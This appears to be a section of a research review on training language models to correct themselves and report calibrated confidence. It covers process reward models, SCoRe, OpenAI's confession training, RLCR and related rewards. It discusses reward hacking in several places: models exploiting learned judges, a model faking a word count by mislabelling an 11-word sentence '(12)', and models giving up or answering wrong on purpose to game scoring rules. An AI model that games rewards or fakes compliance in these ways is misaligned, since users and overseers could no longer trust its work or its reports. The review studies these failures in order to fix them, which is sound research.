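The rule also works only where a computer can mark the answer. For other tasks, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to score the first one's output. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning because, over a long training run, the model being trained tends to find and exploit their mistakes. It did use one to reward helpfulness, and saw this problem in one run, where the reward kept rising while performance on programming-contest problems fell.

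### Rewarding each step

Process supervision gives a model feedback on every step of its reasoning, which shows where a solution went wrong in a way that a reward for the final answer can't. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of it in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They paid people to read 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They then used the resulting 800,000 labels to train a version of GPT-4, called a process reward model, to predict after each step whether that step was right.

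The process reward model scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the steps. Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem, kept the highest-scoring one, and got 78.2% of 500 test problems right. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, the same method reached 72.9%. A reward model trained only on final answers reached 63.8% on those questions, and taking the most common answer reached 61.3%.

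The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which both were trained on the same ones. The model trained with step feedback still did better by a clear margin, partly because a final-answer label marks a solution as good even when faulty reasoning leads to the right answer.

Lightman and colleagues tested a separate checker and didn't use its step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. As *VeriGate* (2026) points out, a process reward model is a learned judge, so it can be biased, and a model trained on its scores can exploit it. Multiplying the step probabilities creates one possible loophole. Ten steps at 98% each score 0.82 and thirty score 0.55, so a model could raise its score by writing fewer steps or by including a doubtful step in a longer one. *VeriGate* tries to add step feedback to GRPO while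 keeping the more reliable final-answer check.

Labeling each step of a solution as right or wrong is expensive, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a way to train a model without these labels. The model reads a finished solution, reasons about it, and judges whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on whether that judgment is correct. Judgments based on finding the faulty step are more likely to be correct, so training also strengthens the model's step-by-step checking.

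The paper gives a mathematical argument for why this should happen, but the argument assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome and that the model cannot reach an accurate verdict without its written reasoning. The first assumption fails when a flawed solution reaches the right answer, which is the case step labels were meant to detect.

Even small models can find some mistakes. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) planted a single error in chains of arithmetic and in worked equations, and asked Qwen3-4B to name the earliest wrong step. The model often picked the right step but sometimes picked a later one. A planted error in a tidy solution is probably easier for a model to find than its own mistake, because the misunderstanding that caused its mistake is likely to persist during the review.

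### Rewarding a better second attempt

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer, review their answer and answer again, which Huang and colleagues had only prompted models to do. They first tried collecting examples of successful corrections and training the model to imitate them.

Imitation failed in two ways. The model got better at correcting the old mistakes in its training data, but worse at correcting the new mistakes it now made. It also learned to avoid making changes, and often returned its first answer unedited.

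Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt also produced a model that rarely changed its first answer. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by learning to fix its errors or by learning to get the answer right the first time and then repeat it. Only learning to fix errors helps when the model initially gets a new problem wrong.

Their method, SCoRe, tries to make correction the more attractive strategy. In its first stage, training rewards right second attempts while holding the first attempts close to those of the original model, which keeps the two from becoming copies of each other. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward is

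$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

leaving aside a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1. With α = 2, repairing a wrong answer earns 3, being right twice earns 2, being wrong twice earns 0, and spoiling a right answer earns −1.

With these numbers, a wrong first attempt followed by a right one gets a higher reward than two right ones, so a model could increase its reward by getting the first attempt wrong on purpose. The drift penalty discourages this, and the model doesn't seem to have done it in mathematics, where its first attempts improved. In programming, its first attempts got very slightly worse.

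The table gives the share of all problems in each category. The mathematics results are for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems, and the programming results are for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| Task and method | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, prompting only | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, imitating corrections | 52.4% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 54.2% |
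| Mathematics, SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |
| Programming, prompting only | 53.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 56.7% |
| Programming, SCoRe | 52.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 64.6% |

In mathematics, the effect of reviewing went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model became only slightly better at correcting wrong answers, and still failed to correct about six of every seven. In programming, by contrast, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

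SCoRe also passes the test that Huang and colleagues had proposed, which compares methods using the same number of solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half of those 32 for revisions raised it by 10.5. Training the same model only on single attempts produced slightly better first answers (61.8%), but accuracy fell to 59.4% after the model reviewed them. So at least for this model, rewarding final answers didn't teach it to correct a finished solution.

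SCoRe is limited because Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction and prompted every review instead of letting the model decide when one was worthwhile.

### Rewarding an honest report

A model can review its answer without revising it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After answering, the model is asked for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

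A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. So a model that took a shortcut keeps any reward from the shortcut and gets more for admitting it. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), four of the OpenAI researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and still keep the original reward.

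In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it put a number in brackets after each sentence to appear to comply. It labelled an 11-word opening sentence "(12)". In its confession, it reported that the sentence didn't appear to have 12 words and that it hadn't followed the instruction.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4% probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all responses, not of violations, so the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if half of the responses broke an instruction, and 44% if one in ten did.

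A model can also game a confession reward, because the judge is itself a model. OpenAI tested this by training both the answers and the confessions against a deliberately weak judge. The model got better at fooling the judge with its answers while their actual quality fell. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI attributes this to the truth, with evidence, usually being easier to tell than a consistent invented story. That is plausible, but OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and it used relatively little data and computation.

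Confessions help less with ordinary wrong answers. OpenAI found that nearly all the violations that confessions missed happened when the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake. A model can confess to deliberately faking a word count, but not to giving a wrong date that it hasn't recognised as wrong.

### Does reflection change the answer?

Reasoning models now write a lot of checking without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this checking achieves. They analysed 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models, using another language model to find every point in the chain of thought where a possible final answer appeared. People who checked a sample of the answers it found agreed with 94% of them. The researchers called the text between one such answer and the next a reflection.

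More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure is less damning than it sounds, because many first answers were already right and had nothing to correct. A more useful measure is how often a wrong answer is followed by a right one, which Kang and colleagues put at only about 4% to 6% for two smaller models that they had trained to imitate longer reasoning. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found much the same in DeepSeek-R1, where checking after the first answer fixed five failed answers, all by correcting their format.

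Still, the reviews in these eight models did slightly more good than harm, a better result than Huang and colleagues found when they prompted older models. But the models had to generate a lot of text to get this improvement.

Models that reflect more also get more answers right, but in two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after reinforcement learning, most of the gain came from better first answers. In the smaller model, better first answers raised accuracy by 7.7 points and reflection raised it by 0.1. In the larger model, better first answers added 4.6 points and reflection added 0.3.

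Training by imitation gave the same result. Kang and colleagues prepared several training sets of equal length, in which the example solutions stopped after the first possible answer, the second or a later one, up to the sixth. Models trained on the examples with the most reflection scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the examples with the least, and almost all of the difference came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that long examples show several ways to reach a solution, which helps a model solve new problems on the first try.

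They also tried to teach correction directly, by varying the share of examples, from none to all, in which a wrong answer becomes right. Changing the share made no consistent difference to how often the trained models fixed their own errors. This agrees with what Kumar and colleagues found about imitation.

This evidence has an important gap because the method counts as reflection only what comes after a complete answer. If a model notices a slip halfway through a calculation and corrects it, the correction is counted as a better first answer. Some of the improvement in first answers may therefore come from better checking along the way. The "aha moment" that DeepSeek reports, where the model stops in the middle of some algebra and starts again, would not count as reflection under this method.

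Late checking also matters more on hard problems. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer, it used 30% fewer tokens and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On a difficult 2025 competition, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. The models reflected most on the easy problems, where reflection could improve accuracy least.

### Does longer reasoning help a model notice its errors?

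A review that leaves a wrong answer in place can still be useful if it makes the model less confident in that answer. The evidence for this benefit is more encouraging. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exact count may be off, because the paper's tables give identical figures for two of the six reasoning models, which looks like a copying error.

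Trivia questions give the cleanest comparison, because extra reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-32B got 71.8% right with an ECE of 0.129, while a reasoning version got 72.7% right with an ECE of 0.042. The reasoning version's confidence was much closer to its accuracy, but it was barely better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.782 compared with 0.769. In another pair of models, AUROC rose more, from 0.675 to 0.777.

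Yoon and colleagues edited that reasoning model's chains of thought to find out which part of the reasoning mattered, then asked it again for an answer and a confidence level. The edits barely changed accuracy. Removing the passages in which the model discussed its own confidence raised the ECE on the trivia questions only from 0.042 to 0.063, but removing the rejected alternatives and the backtracking raised it to 0.161, about as bad as having no chain of thought.

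This suggests that a model can use its written reasoning to judge how confident to be. If it considers Pericles in its chain of thought before settling on Cleisthenes, it can take that reason for doubt into account when it states its confidence. The written reasoning may not, however, reflect what actually produced the answer.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, all released between December 2024 and February 2025. The models' stated confidence was often above 85% for wrong answers. Overconfidence grew as the researchers raised the amount of reasoning from low to medium to high, with the largest increase on questions the models got wrong.

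Mei and colleagues then added a second stage, in which a model read the first chain of thought and rated the answer without being allowed to change it. In the strictest versions, they told the model to look for flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Declining to answer is even harder for models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests models on questions that have no answer or can't be answered from the information given. It found that training for reasoning often made models worse at declining.

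### Why the studies disagree

Part of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less in models that all reasoned. Both can be right if some reasoning improves calibration but a lot more of it doesn't. Consistent with this, calibration didn't reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning by adding "Wait," to the end of the chain of thought.

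The type of question also matters. Mei and colleagues found good calibration on tasks that mostly require recalling a fact and poor calibration on those that require expert knowledge. One guess is that thinking for longer about a trivia question tends to bring up rival answers, whereas on a graduate-level science question a model can build a long argument for a wrong conclusion, and every extra step may make that conclusion look better supported. This would explain why confidence rises most on the wrong answers.

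Another difference is how the models learned to reason. The companies behind the released models trained them on varied data in several stages. In a newer and more controlled comparison, *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with a reward based only on correctness, and measured the ECE of the models' stated confidence before and after training. They tested the models on mathematics similar to the training data, and on less similar trivia, science and multi-step factual questions.

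| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Other questions, before | Other questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The same training improved calibration on familiar questions, including mathematics, but worsened it or failed to improve it on unfamiliar ones. Testing only mathematics would have shown only the improvement.

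Even the improved calibration on mathematics is a doubtful success, because it seems to come from higher accuracy and not from lower confidence. If all the miscalibration was overconfidence, adding the ECE to the accuracy gives the average confidence. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, this was about 98% before training and 99% after, while accuracy rose from 56% to 67%. On the other questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 47% while average confidence rose from about 85% to 95%. The AUROC also fell there, from 0.65 to 0.55, so the model's confidence became less useful for finding errors even as it made more of them.

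Unanswerable questions pose a different problem, because the fault may lie in the question rather than the reasoning. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that defines x by the equation cos(arctan x) = x and asks for x² + y, but never defines y. A model can correctly work out that x² is about 0.618 and find no mistake in any line of its algebra, but it still has to notice that the question can't be answered without y. The paper describes earlier work in which models trained by reinforcement learning tended to invent the missing condition and answer confidently.

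In most data sets for correctness-only training, every problem is assumed to have a solution, so a response that points out missing information instead of answering never earns a reward. Longer reasoning may even make the model less likely to point out what is missing, since it has more chances to invent an assumption that makes the problem solvable.

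## How can a model be trained to state an accurate probability?

Training only for correctness doesn't score a model's stated confidence, so one remedy is to train on that number directly. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) took this approach. According to Damani and colleagues, it fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to predict a confidence from a question and an answer, using the model's measured accuracy as the target. If the model gets a certain kind of question right 60% of the time, the training examples for those questions give 60% as the target confidence.

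Researchers have to collect such targets in advance, so the targets reflect how accurate the model was at that time. If later training makes the model better at arithmetic, the old arithmetic targets will be too low. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores each answer and its confidence as the model produces them.

Two early methods used proper scoring rules as rewards. *SaySelf* (2024) first taught a model to state its measured accuracy and then rewarded it with the Brier score. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) used the logarithmic score with a cap on the penalty. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues point out that such methods treat accuracy as secondary. This does little harm if the answers are already fixed, but a reasoning model writes its answer and its confidence in one response,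 so a reward for confidence alone can also change the answer.

### A reward for being right and being honest

Damani and colleagues combined the two aims in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with that answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

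$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

A right answer at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong answer at 90% loses 0.81, while a wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The correctness term is then worth p on average, and the average Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting the penalty gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when q = p, so for any given answer the model earns the most by reporting its true chance of being right. It then earns p² on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer that is more likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns 0.36 on average by reporting 60% and 0.20 by reporting 100%. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance would earn it at most 0.09 on average.

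Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same reward from the decision about whether to answer. The derivation assumes many users, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each user accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least their threshold t. An accepted answer scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong. A declined answer scores 2t − 1, which equals the expected score of an accepted answer whose probability of being right is t. The average score across users is exactly the RLCR reward.

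For example, suppose the model states 70% and is right. Seven-tenths of the users accept the answer and score 1. The others decline and score 0.7 on average, so the overall average is 0.91, which the RLCR formula also gives. If the answer is wrong, both calculations give −0.49. RLCR therefore suits a developer who doesn't know how cautious users will be. A developer who knew that most users needed 90% confidence to accept an answer could give the thresholds around 90% more weight, and the model would still expect to score best by stating the probability it believes.

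The proof describes the best possible behaviour under the reward but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Calculating the reward also requires some way to determine whether each answer is right, such as an answer key.

### When a wrong answer pays better

A model can always give an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", and state a confidence of 0%. Under RLCR this earns 0, while an honest attempt with any chance of being right earns more on average. Some similar-looking rewards make the deliberately wrong answer the better choice. The table gives the average reward for an honest report at four probabilities of being right.

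| Reward | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 0 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | +0.28 |
| RLCR | 0 | +0.09 | +0.25 | +0.49 |

Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer scores better on average than any answer that leaves some doubt. When the reward is correctness plus the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer does better than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. With correctness and a double Brier penalty, that threshold is 50%. All of these rewards still favour honest confidence once the model has chosen its answer, but they can also lead it to choose a wrong answer on purpose.

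Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this problem, which is in effect that a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence. RLCR always meets this condition, because a right answer at confidence q earns 2q more than a wrong one. Correctness plus the logarithmic score does not, because an answer stated at 1% confidence earns about −3.6 if it is right and about −0.01 if it is wrong.

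To see whether a model would exploit this, Damani and colleagues built a guessing game with five options of unknown probability. The model saw up to five past draws and could either predict the next one or answer −1 to give up. The version trained with the logarithmic score gave up almost every time and stated a confidence of 0%, so it was perfectly calibrated but never predicted a draw correctly. The RLCR version predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs, the logarithmic version didn't collapse in this way and scored only slightly below RLCR.

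Tan and colleagues later found the collapse in accuracy on ordinary training data. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. Rewarding the model with the Brier or logarithmic score alone drove accuracy to almost zero on all four data sets. Rewarding correctness plus the logarithmic score did the same on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems. On HotpotQA questions with some of the source paragraphs removed, that combined reward cut accuracy from 63% to 20% in the easiest group and from 21% to 2% in the hardest. With all the paragraphs included, accuracy fell by only one point. RLCR's accuracy stayed within about two points of that of correctness-only training throughout.

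The break-even points explain only part of this pattern. A model that is usually right has few questions on which giving up increases its expected reward. But on the hardest problems in Big-Math, another mathematics set, correctness-only training reached 32%, and adding the logarithmic score lowered that only to 27%. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model finds the loophole, but they found no sign of the problem when they cut the logarithmic score to about a fifth of its usual weight. Giving up then increases the expected reward only when an answer has less than about a 1.3% chance of being right, and a floor of about 0.5% on the stated confidence removes even that incentive.

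### What RLCR achieved

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither. They used GRPO but left out the step that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec later identified that step as a cause of overconfidence. A second run used 15,000 mathematics problems.

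The table compares RLCR with correctness-only training. In the rows marked "with classifier", a separate 7-billion-parameter model learned to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. "Familiar" questions resemble the training data, and the "unfamiliar" figures are averages over five or six other data sets.

| Training data and method | Familiar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
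|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
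| Mathematics, warm-up then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The model trained only for correctness gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. The RLCR model used the whole range, and its accuracy at each confidence level was about equal to that confidence.

The improvement in finding errors was smaller. Assigning 62% confidence to every HotpotQA answer would give a Brier score of about 0.24, and RLCR scored 0.21. The correctness-only model's token probabilities also ranked its HotpotQA answers slightly better (an AUROC of 0.72) than RLCR's stated confidence ranked its own. RLCR's clearest gain in ranking came on questions unlike the training data, where its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for those token probabilities.

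An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. If all of the error were overconfidence, answers given at 80% confidence would be right about 59% of the time. Damani and colleagues acknowledge much room for improvement and suggest more varied training data. Calibration also differed between data sets, which the average doesn't show. The correctness-only model gave 85% to 100% confidence on every question in every data set, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where every method got about 90% right.

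RLCR also worked on two other models, but less well. The ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with the newer Qwen3-8B. The AUROC rose only to 0.58 for both models, so their confidence was still a poor guide to which of their HotpotQA answers were right.

In mathematics, the RLCR model's written analyses were generic and seldom mentioned particular steps of the solution. Damani and colleagues therefore tried a warm-up in which the model imitated 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, matching the separate classifier's, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%.

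Most of the loss, which at first looked like catastrophic forgetting (new training erasing old abilities), was a formatting habit from training on numerical answers. Damani and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. When they added a line to the prompt telling it not to insert numbers if the question had nothing to do with mathematics, accuracy recovered to 49.8%. The habit is easy to fix once someone notices it, but a user would still have received the wrong answer.

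### The reward or the written analysis?

RLCR changes the reward and also requires the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues tested the RLCR model without the analysis and the correctness-only model with it.

| Reward in training | Analysis written in the test | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar ECE | Tokens per HotpotQA answer |
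|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

The reward improves calibration far more than having the model discuss its doubts. Asking an overconfident model to discuss its doubts barely improved its calibration on HotpotQA, while the model trained with a calibration reward (RLCR) kept most of its gain when it skipped the discussion. However, the RLCR model had written analyses of its uncertainty throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the reward would work on a model that had never written them.

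A further test suggests that the analyses do contain useful information. Damani and colleagues removed the confidence figures from the RLCR model's responses and trained classifiers to predict from the remaining text whether each answer was right. Small classifiers did better with these responses than with the correctness-only model's responses, which contained no analysis. Classifiers with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with either, apparently because they can find the weak points in a solution without having them spelled out.

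### Using the probabilities to choose an answer

If a model tends to be right more often when it states higher confidence, its confidence can help choose among several attempts at the same question. Majority voting takes the most common answer, while confidence-weighted voting adds up the stated confidences for each answer and takes the answer with the highest total. If three attempts give 1912 at 30% confidence each and two give 1915 at 80% each, majority voting picks 1912, but weighted voting picks 1915, by 1.6 to 0.9.

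Averaged over seven data sets, weighted voting with the RLCR model was more accurate than majority voting, taking the single most confident answer, or weighting votes by the model's token probabilities. Damani and colleagues also sampled several analyses of the same answer and averaged the resulting confidences. This helped only modestly, because the confidences rarely differed much between analyses.

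Sampling different answers also provides a check that needs no answer key. If only one answer can be right, the model's confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar questions they often exceeded 100%, meaning the model had given high confidence to contradictory answers. The correctness-only model's totals were further above 100%.

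### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

In theory, RLCR creates no conflict between accuracy and calibration, and Damani and colleagues found almost none on questions like those in training. Other groups have found larger losses of accuracy. When Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics, RLCR's accuracy on mathematics was lower than that of correctness-only training by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 7.4 points for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

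Ma and colleagues offer an explanation. They prove that if a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, the update that most improves accuracy and the update that most improves calibration point in partly opposite directions. This is consistent with the RLCR proof, which is about the best final behaviour. The two updates can conflict during training even if one final state would satisfy both goals.

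The shape of the reward may also affect accuracy. Under correctness-only training, raising the chance of a right answer from 20% to 30% adds 0.10 to the average reward. Under RLCR it adds only 0.05, because 0.3² − 0.2² = 0.05, so the model has less to gain from improving on hard problems. Tan and colleagues tested a reward that adds only about 0.03 for the same improvement. It satisfies their conditions for a safe reward, but it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on DeepMath-103K by 13 to 20 points, depending on problem difficulty. It caused almost no loss on Big-Math, so a weak incentive can't fully explain the drop.

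Tan and colleagues designed that reward to punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. It penalises a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence by about 3.6, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. They built a family of such rewards, each of which is highest on average when the model states the true probability but penalises overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Training mostly moved models in the intended direction. Developers can therefore use these rewards to make the remaining errors lean towards caution, although the DeepMath result shows that doing so can have serious drawbacks.

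Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, separates the two goals by giving the answer tokens one reward and the confidence tokens another, so a poor confidence figure can't discourage good reasoning. An answer with a 40% chance of being right still turns out either right or wrong, so a single outcome is a noisy measure of that chance. DCPO therefore also uses the share of correct answers in each GRPO group as a target for confidence. On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B trained this way matched ordinary GRPO in accuracy and beat RLCR by 4.3%. Its ECE was 0.128, down from 0.435 before training.

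The share of right answers in the group gives the chance of success on the question, which can differ from the chance that a particular answer is right. If three of eight answers are right, all eight get the same target of 37.5%, which can't teach the model to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. DCPO therefore keeps the individual outcome as part of the signal. Tan and colleagues also object that its reward, based on the plain distance between confidence and measured accuracy, isn't a proper scoring rule.

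Separating the rewards doesn't guarantee better confidence estimates, either. Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence of a model that had finished correctness-only training. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the AUROC was 0.53, well below RLCR's 0.69. They suggest that learning to answer and to estimate confidence together may help, or that a model already trained only for correctness is a poor starting point.

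### Taking the target from disagreement

Another way to get a smoother target is to measure how much a model's answers vary. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then computed an entropy score, which is low when the answers have similar meanings and high when their meanings vary widely.

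That score isn't a probability, so they converted it into an estimated chance of error with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a set of marked answers. Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to read a question with one fixed answer, reason about its uncertainty and state that estimate. The reward falls as the stated figure gets further from the target. Using plain distance is safe here because the target is a probability rather than a 0 or a 1. After training, the model can produce its estimate from one short piece of reasoning instead of many sampled answers.

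On trivia questions like those in training, the ECE fell to 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a version trained with the Brier score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that neither version had trained on, the ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.33 for the Brier version. The two versions were about equally good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones by confidence. The Brier version had a slightly higher AUROC on trivia (0.83 against 0.82), and both scored 0.67 on GSM8K. So the entropy targets mainly brought the model's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

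The comparison doesn't show that entropy targets beat RLCR, because the Brier version learned only to judge fixed answers and had no correctness reward. It may also have had the flaw that Bereket and Leskovec found, if GRPO still divided by the standard deviation. A single unfamiliar data set is weak evidence that the method transfers. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also has low entropy, so the target trains it to be confident in that answer.

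### Confidence in the reasoning

RLCR looks only at the final answer, so a right answer reached by faulty reasoning still pushes confidence up. Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, asks the model for a second figure, its confidence that the reasoning is sound. If a is the confidence in the answer and c the confidence in the reasoning, the method subtracts an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 (a-c)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_2\, c^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

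The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of each penalty. When the answer is right, the model gets the full reward only if its confidence in the answer matches its confidence in the reasoning. When the answer is wrong, any confidence in the reasoning lowers the reward further.

After training on mathematics with RL-ARC, all three models had a lower ECE on unfamiliar questions than with RLCR: 0.16 against 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.17 against 0.22 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.19 against 0.28 for the Llama model. RL-ARC also recovered some of the accuracy that RLCR had lost. Ranking hardly changed. The AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for Qwen3-8B and stayed the same for the other two.

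The combined penalty removes RLCR's guarantee of honesty. If both weights are 1 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating about 48%. Some understatement might be useful on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, but Lee and Lee's ablation doesn't show that this caused the gain. With only the penalty for wrong answers, the ECE for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.15, slightly better than with both penalties. Under that penalty alone, the model still does best by stating the true probability as its confidence in the answer, because it can avoid the penalty entirely by reporting no confidence in its reasoning. Perhaps training the model to report less confidence in its reasoning also lowers its stated confidence in the answer, since the same model writes both.

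Wu and colleagues had the model attach a confidence to each claim in its solution, although training still checked only the final answer. They tried two ways of combining these confidences into one figure. Multiplying them allows the model to lower its confidence slightly on every claim. Ten claims at 80% each give an overall confidence of 11%, which suits a wrong solution but doesn't show where the error is. Taking the lowest confidence encourages the model to give the weakest claim a low figure. On very hard mathematics problems, with GPT-5 judging the claims, taking the minimum gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 for the model before training.

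### Several answers with a probability for each

If a model gives a doctor only its leading diagnosis, with a 40% chance of being right, the doctor doesn't learn what the alternatives are. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), Puri, Damani and colleagues extend RLCR to a set of answers. The model gives K different answers within one chain of thought, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score over the set. In one example, the model assigns 40% to tuberculosis, 30% to pneumonia and 30% to bronchitis based on a patient's symptoms.

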